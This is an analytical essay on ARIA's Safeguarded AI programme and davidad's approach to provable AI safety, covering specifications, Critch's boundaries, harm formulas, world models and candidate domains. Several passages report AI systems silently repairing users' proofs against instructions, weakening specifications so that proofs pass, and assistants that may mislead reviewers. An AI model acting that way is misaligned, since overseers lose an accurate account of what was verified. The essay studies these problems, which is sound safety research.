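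Translation systems also correct people's mistakes without telling them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check each step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented fewer than 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) but nearly a fifth of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). In a common case, a student left out a matrix operation, the faulty step would not compile, and the system repaired it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-6 turned a wrong English proof into a correct Lean one.

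If the AI corrects a person's mistake without telling them, the model may improve, but the audit is undermined. For example, if an engineer misstates how a transformer fails and the AI formalises a different rule, the engineer may approve the patch believing that it contains the rule as they stated it. Anyone who later reads only the English description will be wrong about what the proof covers.

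### Whether reviewers notice

A commenter on Dalrymple's post objects that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Since people would have to use informal judgement to decide whether a specification is any good, the commenter asks why they shouldn't drop the specification and use that judgement directly.

Dalrymple replies that informal judgement is too inconsistent, because people disagree with each other and the same person may judge two equivalent situations differently. He also needs only a cautious specification that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, rather than one that includes everything people value. He compares this to law, where increasingly formal rules about what is definitely bad seem to have reduced bad things overall. To address the difficulty of reading such a large model, he points to code review,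 help from AI, and the hope that descriptions can be compact.

This is a reasonable defence of having a specification, but experiments support the commenter's doubts about readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Participants judged whether the rules would keep a player out of harm and let it complete its task, and were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve what they saw, so they did better on valid rules and worse on faulty ones, whereas an auditor should lean towards rejecting.

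Training helps but doesn't solve the problem. Familiarity with formal methods affected how well Siu's participants did, but *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that researchers who work with temporal logic make mistakes similar to those of learners, most commonly when translating English into logic. Experts also overlook gaps in short specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, without duplicates.

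The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks, because Google can also find errors by running its code. Tests, crashes and user complaints can reveal what reviewers missed, whereas an error in a model of rare disasters may go unnoticed until a disaster happens.

People do much better when they judge concrete examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about them. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should include 2 once or twice. In a small study with 15 professional developers and short programs, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) notes that most research on generated specifications relies on automatic scoring, so there is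 little evidence about how accurately programmers can review them.

### Help from an AI that may mislead

Dalrymple thinks AI assistants can help reviewers, but he warns that language models are often untruthful, so reading their explanations of a formal model can't replace understanding the model itself. An assistant may also have an incentive to get the specification wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that an AI can make a proof easier by weakening the specification. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann says ARIA's approach assumes that people can benefit from AI without blindly trusting it. Ammann lists how much they can benefit as an open question that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

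Reviewers can still use an untrusted assistant when it gives them something they can check. If it finds a sequence of events in which a power line carries more current the hotter it gets, a simulator can confirm that the model allows this, and an engineer can see that the behavior is wrong. But if the assistant reports that it found nothing, the reviewers have to trust that it searched properly and told the truth.

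People could ask several AI assistants to audit the model. *Vero* (2026) reports an audit of specifications for verified software in which Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 defects and Codex found 30. They found 38 in total, 25 of which both found. If the two had missed defects independently, the standard estimate of the total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, leaving about two undiscovered. But similar AI systems probably miss similar defects, so the real number could be higher. The defects also included contradictions and false claims, which attempts at proof can expose, but such attempts would not expose a consistent rule that means the wrong thing.

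Another method is to introduce errors deliberately and check whether verification catches them. *MutDafny* presents a tool that makes small changes to a program, similar to ordinary programming errors. If the altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to exclude the error. Reviewers of the grid model could similarly change a policy so that it cuts power to a hospital. If the altered policy still passed, they would discover that the hospital rule applied to nothing.

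OAA's modellers would also search the model for absurd trajectories, meaning sequences of events that it allows but no expert would believe. The most similar existing search is Specula's. Cheng and colleagues attribute 200 of the bugs Specula found to an automatic search through its models' possible behaviour. For 187 of those, the search returned the shortest sequence of events that led to the failure, which is easier for a person to follow. But Specula's search relied on written rules that defined a failure, whereas OAA's modellers would have to predict what an expert would find absurd, including things that no one has thought to rule out.

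Even a perfect search of this kind would miss the cracked lid on the water tank, because every trajectory in that model looks normal and a real one is missing. Reviewers would also need to propose plausible events, such as rain getting into the tank, and check whether the model allows them. This second check matters more for safety, since leaving out a real event is more dangerous than including an impossible one.

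### ARIA's interfaces

ARIA assigned this problem to Technical Area 1.3 (TA1.3), originally called Human-Computer Interfaces and now Interaction Paradigms. In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m for three to six teams to build interfaces and the software behind them. The interfaces were meant to help experts audit and edit models, write specifications, and inspect sample trajectories, either as spot checks or in a more thorough search for flaws. ARIA planned to decide after 12 months whether each team should continue, and to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme.

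HASH, which makes software for modelling organisations and their processes, leads TA1.3. Its project UHURA is an interface for people without mathematical training. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, says the hard part is choosing how much detail to show. A supply chain that looks like ten steps may have 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for when things go wrong. Much of this is in people's heads and not in any company's data. The chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, adds that it can take a while to discover that two people mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

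HASH has also released Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, and Brunch, which interviews users about a rough idea and turns their answers into a structured specification. The documentation for *Brunch* (2026) describes it as immature and suitable only for experimentation. For a related project on medicine supply chains, HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals and built models of the processes they described. The interviews helped HASH learn what to model but didn't test whether people can find mistakes in the models.

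Neither the interview nor Brunch's documentation reports such a test. HASH could run one without a finished world model by planting known errors in a small supply-chain model, having one group of experts review it with the new tools and another without them, and counting how many errors each group finds.

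## Writing safety rules that are sufficient without being a full theory of value

Nobody knows how to write a specification of everything people value. OAA can do without one if Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is true ("deontic" means relating to duties and prohibitions).

Dalrymple states the hypothesis in terms of features of a finite course of events *τ* in the world model. Let *f*₁(*τ*), …, *fₖ*(*τ*) be the values of these features, with zero meaning that nothing of that kind went wrong. The hypothesis is that people can find features they understand for which

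- if every *fᵢ*(*τ*) is near 0, humanity very probably survives, and
- technology within reach of present science can keep every *fᵢ*(*τ*) at 0 with high probability.

It is hard to find one list that meets both conditions, although each is easy to meet alone. Any policy complies with an empty list, and a list that required a perfect world would protect humanity.

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple compares writing safety rules to protecting hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. This works because loud sound damages hearing in a known way, and a single number measures its loudness. But the limit doesn't protect against ear infections, and rules for an AI have to cover every way it might cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple hopes only for rules that are good enough for a few weeks, until people find something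 better. Kolly and Segerie think it could be risky to rely on a partial solution for decades while the AI carries out a project that greatly influences the world.

The list can include positive requirements as well as prohibitions. One of Dalrymple's examples is that everyone should have the resources for at least their previous standard of living.

### Turning wishes into rules

Dalrymple believes a system for this purpose needs to know very little of what humans value. He would therefore rather have people tell the elicitors what they want and get it back as formal rules they can read, whereas Russell and some other researchers would have an AI infer people's values from their behaviour. Typical rules would forbid the AI to raise anyone's probability of dying or to physically hurt them, and a few other rules would describe the AI's task. People's wishes will often conflict, and the bargaining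 solver is meant to handle those conflicts.

Suppose a resident depends on a ventilator with a battery that lasts four hours. They tell an elicitor that they can't be without power for long, and after some questions it proposes a rule that no outage at their address may exceed four hours. Another elicitor then searches for events that obey the rule but would horrify people. It finds one where the power fails for three hours and fifty minutes, returns for ten minutes, and fails again. Each outage obeys the rule, but the battery doesn't have time to recharge between them and the ventilator stops. A better rule would require the battery's charge to stay above zero.

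This method finds gaps one at a time and may miss some. Dalrymple therefore wanted a general rule that would cover many harms at once, including ones no elicitor imagines. His favourite in January 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", as quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He considered this far less ambitious than capturing human values.

### Measuring what crosses a boundary

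A boundary here is whatever separates the inside of a living thing from the rest of the world. Lakin, in *agent membranes and causal distance*, gives the example of a bacterium, whose membrane protects its internal processes from outside influences. The mathematics comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the state of the whole world at time *t* into four parts:

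- *Vₜ*, the inside, such as a person's organs and thoughts
- *Aₜ*, the active boundary, through which the person acts
- *Pₜ*, the passive boundary, through which the person perceives
- *Eₜ*, the environment, meaning everything else

If *A* and *P* separate the person from the environment perfectly, they form a *Markov blanket*. Anyone who knows the present state of the person and their boundary then gains nothing from also knowing the environment when they predict what the person will do or think next. Critch calls any departure from this *infiltration* and measures it as

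I(*Vₜ*₊₁, *Aₜ*₊₁ ; *Eₜ* | *Vₜ*, *Aₜ*, *Pₜ*).

This is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the environment provides about the person's next state to someone who already knows *V*, *A* and *P*. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures the information that leaks out other than through the person's actions, as would happen if a machine could read the person's mind.

Suppose someone has secretly implanted a chip that can move a person's arm. A distant transmitter sends it a signal in half of all minutes, at random, and the person can't sense the signal and would otherwise keep still. If the chip always obeys, the signal settles whether the arm moves, and infiltration is one bit per minute. If the chip responds to only one signal in ten, the arm moves in 5% of minutes, and infiltration is

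*H*(0.05) − ½*H*(0.1) ≈ 0.286 − 0.235 ≈ 0.05 bits,

where *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*.

Critch leaves open whether to average the values for each minute or take their maximum. The choice matters a lot for safety. If the chip works perfectly but is active for only one minute in a week, the maximum is one bit, while the average is about 0.0001 bits.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer account of Critch's work, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Critch himself allows for consent. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but neither cell violates the other's, because each opens according to its own decision rule. In OAA, each person's violation score could be one of the features that a policy must keep near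 zero. The score could not be exactly zero, because real boundaries leak and even careful people catch viruses.

Bits are a poor measure of damage, though. If a policy is certain to shoot someone, an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from seeing the gun, so the infiltration is zero. Critch also measures how badly a decision rule predicts the person's behaviour, which should work better here. A dead person no longer follows the rule they followed in life, so the error is large.

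### What boundaries cover

Kolly and Segerie's post includes Dalrymple's explanation of what protecting boundaries would cover. It would stop people dying of violence or pandemics, because bullets and viruses come from outside the body. It probably would not stop them dying of cancer, which develops inside the body, so an AI would have to cross the boundaries it was protecting to prevent every case. Doctors could still treat cancer, but the specification would not guarantee a cure. The distinction between inside and outside is less clear than this suggests, because chemicals in drinking water cause some cancers.

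Abram Demski, another safety researcher, doubted that a Markov blanket could follow a moving creature. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* explains that if the variables describe small, fixed regions of space and time, a different set of regions surrounds a grasshopper after each jump. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* replies that blankets depend on statistical independence and don't have to consist of fixed regions, but admits to having no full answer for moving things. Demski no longer endorses the claim that agents' boundaries are not Markov blankets.

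The problem is smaller for OAA than for an AI that must discover people in raw physical data. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an exchange from February 2024, Dalrymple says he mainly expects humans to help decide what kinds of things the world model contains. Someone could then identify the things with boundaries. He also says the current mathematics relies on a single clock for the whole world, which he calls "clearly inadequate".

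In the same exchange, he says he is aiming for formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries would not be enough and that clean air and water, among other things, would need separate rules.

### Persuasion and consent

The infiltration formula treats *Pₜ*, what the person perceives, as already known. A lie reaches its victim through the ears or eyes, so it adds nothing to the score, even if it persuades the victim to hand over their savings. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* says it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your ordinary senses. The commenter suggests shutting out all input until you are ready for it, or depending on some kindness in your surroundings.

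For bounded tasks, OAA can use a milder remedy like the solar-panel robots' script. This would not work for an AI that advises ministers, because its job is to change what they think. Critch wants AI systems not to interfere with people's perceptions in ways that make them less able to decide for themselves. Specifying this would require a formula that distinguishes manipulation from honest argument, but infiltration does not tell the two apart.

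Dalrymple acknowledges the problem of consent. A patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Dalrymple would like to replace simple boundaries with Critch's "boundary protocols", which would let people agree to such a crossing, but says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. The example of the two cells doesn't settle the matter either, because a patient under anaesthetic isn't making decisions. The specification has to account for permission given earlier and what it covered.

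Even a good account of consent would leave some boundaries in dispute. A commenter on the exchange asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much alcohol or exhaled carbon dioxide one person may expose another to. The commenter suggests using the boundaries that local law already protects for matters such as property. This would make a system easier to deploy, but the rules would vary from place to place and no longer follow from a general fact about living things.

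### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Boundaries help define which events are harmful, but not which of them an AI should be held responsible for. The features in Dalrymple's hypothesis describe the whole world, so a murder that had nothing to do with the AI would also raise them. He says in a footnote that only the difference made by the AI's own actions would count during an initial period, while it is building planetary-scale infrastructure.

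ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) turns this into an example specification. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

P(∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, AI, *ω*) and not Harmed(*v*, nothing, *ω*)) < 10⁻⁴.

Here *v* is a person, and *ω* specifies everything the model leaves open, such as the weather and equipment faults. For each *ω*, the model runs once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but not the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

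Consider a heatwave in which a blackout will kill 100 particular people if the controller does nothing.

| What the controller does | Expected deaths | Probability that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| Saves 40 of the 100 and endangers nobody else | 60 | 0 | Passes |
| Saves all 100, with a 1% chance of killing one other person | 0.01 | 1% | Fails |

The last policy is by far the best for the city, but it fails because it exceeds the limit a hundredfold. The 100 people it saves make no difference to the result. If it were certain to kill the other person, it would still save a net 99 lives, but it would exceed the limit by even more.

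A rule that only compared total deaths would let an AI kill one patient for organs that save five. Under ARIA's stricter rule, every resident knows that the AI is very unlikely to sacrifice them for someone else, which should make the rule easier to agree to. But the rule also protects attackers, because a defensive system that injured someone to stop them releasing a virus would have harmed a person who would otherwise have been fine.

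The limit applies to the whole population at once, so if a million people face equal and independent risks, each person's risk has to be below about 1 in 10 billion. The limit doesn't depend on the number of victims, so a policy with a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing everyone in the city passes. Risk also accumulates across policies. If operators approve a new policy every week and each one carries the maximum allowed risk, the chance of at least one such harm is about 0.5% over one year and 5% over ten.

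Checking the formula also requires more than knowing how often people die with and without the AI. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of dying in either case. If the same storms are fatal in both, the probability that the patient dies with the AI but would have survived without it is zero. If different storms are fatal, it can be as high as 1%. Comparing death rates can't distinguish these possibilities. The result depends on how the model represents hidden causes, so reviewers would have to audit that as well.

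### Rules that nothing useful can satisfy

A literal reading of the formula could rule out almost any useful action. When a grid controller changes which streets have working traffic lights, people reach junctions at slightly different moments, and over several months some people die in road accidents who would have lived if the controller had done nothing. In a detailed enough model, the probability of at least one such death would be close to 1, even if the controller made the roads safer overall.

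One solution is to count only certain kinds of harm. In a revision of the thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple asks for specifications that focus on harm caused from within the system itself. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a more precise definition of harm, which can include a list of permitted causal paths. Engineers could count deaths caused by a loss of power at home but not those caused by changes in traffic. But the planner may then find a policy that does its damage along a path they left out.

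Tests of current AI agents suggest that it is hard to be both safe and useful, even when no proof of safety is required. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), which covers 2,787 families of tasks, no system consistently did the authorised work well while reliably blocking covert harm. An add-on called a Thought aligner increased the authorised work completed in all ten configurations tested, and in eight of them the system blocked covert harm at least as well as before. These results are encouraging for everyday agents, but they fall far short of proving that an agent is safe.

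### When doing nothing is the disaster

A safety rule that compares an AI's policy with doing nothing makes sense when the AI is new and people can manage without it. Once the AI runs the power grid, doing nothing may mean switching off the power. Suppose that would kill all 40 patients in an intensive care unit. A policy that kills ten of them would then pass, because those ten would also have died if the AI had done nothing.

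The formula has the opposite problem if the AI stops. A commenter on the boundaries compilation imagines an AI that runs the economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then quits. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Once the AI quits, its behaviour is identical to doing nothing, so the probability that ARIA's formula counts is exactly zero. The compilation's author replies that an AI that had promised to support people would be stealing from them by breaking the agreement. That requires a record of what the AI has promised. Dalrymple's rule about the standard of living needs no such record to forbid quitting, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with inaction.

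A better baseline for the hospital might be the previous controller or a team of human operators. *Counterfactual harm* allows this because its definition takes the default action as an input, which need not be inaction. The paper gives no general method for choosing a default, but it notes that ordinary statements about harm often assume a default. If a doctor withholds a routine treatment, for example, people compare the result with what would have happened if a competent doctor had treated the patient. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead combines causation with a "default utility", a standard for judging how good the outcome is.

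Both of these definitions assign numerical values to outcomes, which solves another problem with ARIA's formula, where "harmed" is either true or false. If someone would have broken an arm without the AI but dies with it, they are harmed in both runs, so the formula doesn't count their death. Numerical values would count it, because death can be scored as worse than a broken arm. But somebody has to choose the values and the default, and a company that wants its controller approved has a reason to choose a low standard.

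### Attempts since 2024

Specifications have remained central to this line of research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components, which are a specification, a world model and a verifier. In May 2026, Ammann still gave a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of what ARIA's language should be able to express.

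*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a related definition: the probability that a decision *d*₁ would have led to harm, given that a baseline decision *d*₀ turned out harmless. Unlike ARIA's formula, this is a conditional probability, which helps when the baseline itself is very likely to lead to harm. If doing nothing would spare a patient only once in 20,000 cases, the probability in ARIA's formula can't exceed 1 in 20,000 for that patient, whatever the AI does, but the conditional probability can be as high as 1. However, the 2025 definition uses the AI's own internal model, which nobody has audited.

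Other researchers let people describe the harm in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) assumes no mathematical definition of harm, because people should make the moral decision about what counts as harmful. A designer describes a harmful event, and the system considers several interpretations of the description so that it can be cautious. A guardrail then estimates how much releasing an answer, rather than abstaining, would change the log-odds of the event. For rare events, this roughly measures the relative change in probability. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 increases the log-odds by about 2.3, as does raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

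This avoids some of the problems of translating English into logic, but the guarantee depends on how well the AI understands the English. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses an earlier guardrail by Bengio and colleagues that rejects an action if the most cautious plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm. That guardrail also treats harm as a yes-or-no variable, which someone else has to define.

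*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that no agreed list of harms exists and that writers rarely define "harm" precisely. It proposes a taxonomy of harms and victims, with formal attributes such as how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. These attributes could help elicitors ask better questions, such as whether a resident minds a brief outage as much as permanent damage to their equipment.

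AI developers' own safety arguments can be even vaguer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind argument about "severe harm" for lacking a formal definition of the term. DeepMind says in another document that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers contrast this with medicine, where they would expect a safety case to name specific patient outcomes, and with the car industry, which has scales for injury severity.

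## Which real-world domains can be modelled and given checkable safety rules

Nobody can check a rule against deadly blackouts unless the world model includes whatever causes blackouts. For a single grid, the list of causes may be manageable. Dalrymple's *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* concerns a much larger model that is good enough to help end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie explain that reality must always be close to at least one model in the set. The simulation must also take little enough compute for an AI to train in it.

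They report that Dalrymple expects this to be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly $5 billion to build. In their account, AI systems would go through 2 million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. They consider this only a bit harder than quickly programming a game as realistic as Microsoft Flight Simulator. However, a world model has to withstand a planner that exploits its errors, which is a stricter test than convincing a game's players.

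A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider, especially given the limits on computing power. On the figures used earlier, having three people audit every line of a 10-million-line model would cost £30m. For a 3-billion-line model, auditing alone would cost £9bn, more than the collider. So Dalrymple's estimate depends heavily on the model being compact, and nobody has built enough of one to know whether it would be.

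Kolly and Segerie also say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model must include. They argue that caution can reduce the amount of modelling required. If an AI might interfere with an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, the checking step would block that action, so nobody would need a unified theory of physics to predict the result.

### Predictions and bounds

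That argument works only because a model can bound events without predicting them accurately. An accurate model matches how often things really happen, and it can be very accurate overall while leaving out something rare. A bounding model allows everything that can really happen, and usually more. If *R* is the set of courses of events that are really possible and *M* is the set that the model allows, a bounding model needs

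*R* ⊆ *M*.

If nothing in *M* breaks a safety rule, nothing in *R* does either. When the model includes probabilities, the true distribution has to lie in the credal set. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set.

The model of the water tank was a bounding one. It allowed between 0 and 5 litres a minute through the open valve, and the proof worked without anyone knowing the actual flow. Steve Omohundro, who has argued with the physicist Max Tegmark that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, gives an example from physics. A weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* obeys *m* *x*″ = −*kx*, where *x* is its distance from rest. Its energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, and the first term can't be negative, so

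|*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*).

If the energy is 1 joule and the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. Establishing this limit doesn't require simulating the motion.

Bounds that are too loose are useless. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post imagines a screen that must truthfully show which program a computer is running, and asks whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw that an AI could use to fake the display. If someone had to verify the whole computer instead, and verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that would count against the comparison with the collider.

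Another commenter replies that the model could be conservative. Training would penalise any action unless the model could rule out, with high confidence, that the action exploits a flaw. This avoids having to list the flaws, but on an ordinary computer a conservative model might be unable to rule this out for much of what a useful AI does. The reviewer who doubted the collider comparison thinks that the objection holds and that Dalrymple wants everything on the computer to be formally verified.

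### ARIA's criteria

ARIA's programme set itself a smaller goal than modelling the world. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, where an AI system would outperform existing operations in both performance and robustness, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. In the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple lists seven criteria that a suitable domain would probably meet:

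- The problem comes in a range of sizes, from almost trivial, through routine and barely practical, to one whose solution would be a game-changer.
- Scientists broadly agree on how the thing works and can measure it in enough detail. It is hard because it has many moving parts or, less preferably, because it takes a lot of computing.
- Small errors about the starting conditions don't swamp the predictions.
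- Unreliability is what currently keeps people from using AI for it.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Controlling it well at large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- Existing methods handle it at some cost or approximately, so there is something to compare the new system with.

Because the problems vary in size, a team can test its method on one with a known answer before relying on it for problems whose answer is unknown. For example, a team could work out a network of two power lines by hand, then move up to a region and a country.

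Some of Dalrymple's own candidates fit the list badly. Weather is highly sensitive to starting conditions, and the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave when they are frightened. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann suggests that scientific models of this kind may need to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. For instance, software could confirm that the healthy, infected, recovered and dead in an epidemic model always add up to the whole population. A model with the wrong infection rate can still pass that check, so it may help a health minister think but can't support a guarantee.

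The table applies the most demanding criteria to four domains, from easiest to hardest.

| Domain | Is the science known? | Is it predictable? | What a safety proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Yes, the code describes itself | Yes, unless the hardware fails | An exact model of the program |
| Electricity grid | Mostly | For hours, less so for weeks | Bounds on demand and failures |
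| Pharmaceutical supply chain | Partly, and much of it is unwritten | Routine orders are, factory closures are not | Bounds on routine delays and probabilities for rare ones |
| Human minds or open-ended biology | No | Rarely | Bounds on what the machine may do, since no adequate model of its effects exists |

### Software and the machine around it

Software is the easiest case because a program is already a formal object. Ammann gives the example of HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann adds that formal verification has historically scaled poorly to larger systems.

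In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a smaller example, which he calls a toy. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data.

These proofs do not guarantee that a mission will succeed. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) writes that engineers used PropCheck to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to fail. They proved nothing about the descent or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software and programming account for about 20% of the risk. Flawless software would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to about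 40%.

A correct program can also cause problems in other systems. One reply to Dickson describes a program whose innocent-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that server and of everything else the program could reach. Software is so suitable because it can be modelled exactly, but the model covers only the software that somebody has chosen to include.

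### A grid with enough in reserve

Dalrymple's thesis lists several tasks for an AI on the grid, including balancing supply and demand in real time, forecasting demand and planning new transmission lines. The safety part of real-time balancing needs surprisingly little prediction.

Suppose a region has three power plants of 400 megawatts each. Demand over the next half-hour will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts, and at most one plant will fail. In the worst case, supply falls to 800 megawatts and the region is 200 short. A battery that can deliver 200 megawatts and holds 100 megawatt-hours will prevent a blackout, whichever plant fails and whatever demand is within that range.

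But each of these limits has to be correct. Another task on Dalrymple's list is keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. If panels missing from the model usually supply 100 megawatts and a cloud covers them, demand on the grid could reach 1,100 megawatts, and the battery would have to hold 150 megawatt-hours.

The assumption that at most one plant fails may be the weakest. If each plant has a 1% chance of failing during a half-hour of severe storm, and the plants fail independently, two or more will fail about three times in 10,000. If the same gusts can disable two plants at once, the probability can be as high as 1.5%. Either way, the smaller battery would violate a rule that limits the chance of a blackout to 1 in 10,000. To cover two failures, the battery has to hold 300 megawatt-hours, three times the original amount.

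The controller still needs an accurate model to save money, for example by charging the battery when electricity is cheap. But if it always keeps the required reserve, a bad forecast raises the bill rather than causing a blackout. Engineers could therefore train the controller in a detailed simulation that may be wrong, and prove its safety in a simpler model with wide limits. This makes a grid a promising domain for OAA, provided that the limits are correct and don't make the grid too expensive to run.

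### Medicines that expire

SAILS, the team behind HASH's interviews and models of medicine supply chains, was one of ARIA's original application teams. ARIA says the team identified and validated the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI and is working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA's summary gives no figures for costs, deliveries or the models' accuracy. The work therefore shows that people can build such models, but it doesn't yet show that a controller based on them would outperform today's planners.

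When ARIA turned to cybersecurity, it dropped a second phase that would have developed physical applications further. Existing projects were to run to completion, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

Supply chains meet most of the criteria. They come in every size, companies already manage them, and mistakes are expensive. They meet the known-science criterion less well because many of the procedures exist only in people's heads, as HASH found. Supply chains also lack the physical limits that make a power grid easier to bound.

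Suppose a hospital uses between 30 and 40 vials of a drug a day, and each vial keeps for 60 days. If deliveries always arrive within 10 days, the hospital can't run out as long as it orders at least 400 more whenever its stock falls to 400. But if the only factory might close for 90 days, the hospital would need 3,600 vials in stock to be sure of lasting that long. If it then used only 30 a day, the stock would take 120 days to use, and half would expire first. Even a very capable AI couldn't design an ordering policy that guarantees supply through the closure.

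The hospital could instead limit the probability of running out, but then somebody has to estimate how often factories close. If experts agree only that the yearly chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, a worst-case planner must assume 1 in 50, which is 200 times a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000. More data might narrow the range, but closures are rare and differ from one another. Finding a second supplier may be more useful, and the hospital could at least use a formal model to see that it needs one.

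### Whether the physical world allows guarantees

Dickson argues that proofs face a more basic problem than rare events, because they apply to systems of symbols. At best, they can give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but they treat the answer as an estimate. Dickson's main example is self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson thinks such a proof would be so valuable that examples would already exist if it were remotely practical.

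Omohundro replied that he accepts most of the specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce and attackers much more dangerous, so he considers the past neglect of formal methods a poor guide to their future. He would redesign machines so that people can prove them safe, rather than verify existing ones as they are, and would start with infrastructure that an AI might attack. His spring example supports this approach because its bound comes from a simple law that a designer can build around. Another commenter doubted that neural networks would have any such simplification. Omohundro agreed that predicting an intelligent system in detail is hard, but said people could still prove that it stays within certain limits.

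Another commenter on Dickson's post complains that Dickson criticises the most extreme claims of Tegmark and Omohundro and then assumes that Dalrymple and colleagues' approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is essentially the same. This is partly fair, because Dickson writes as if the aim were a failure rate of zero, whereas OAA's aim is a small probability of harm across a set of models. But that probability is conditional on the models, so Dickson is right that it isn't a guarantee about the world.

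Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't. A world model does help if people can check it more easily than the policy. That is plausible for the battery, where the limits fit in a paragraph and the controller might be a huge neural network. It is much less plausible when building the model is beyond current science.

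Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one in the proof. The physical machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann accepts that anyone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the right system, and treats this as an open problem for the programme.

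### Biology and human minds

Dickson uses DNA synthesis to show how far science is from some of the necessary models. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested proving that the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating it in a complete human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

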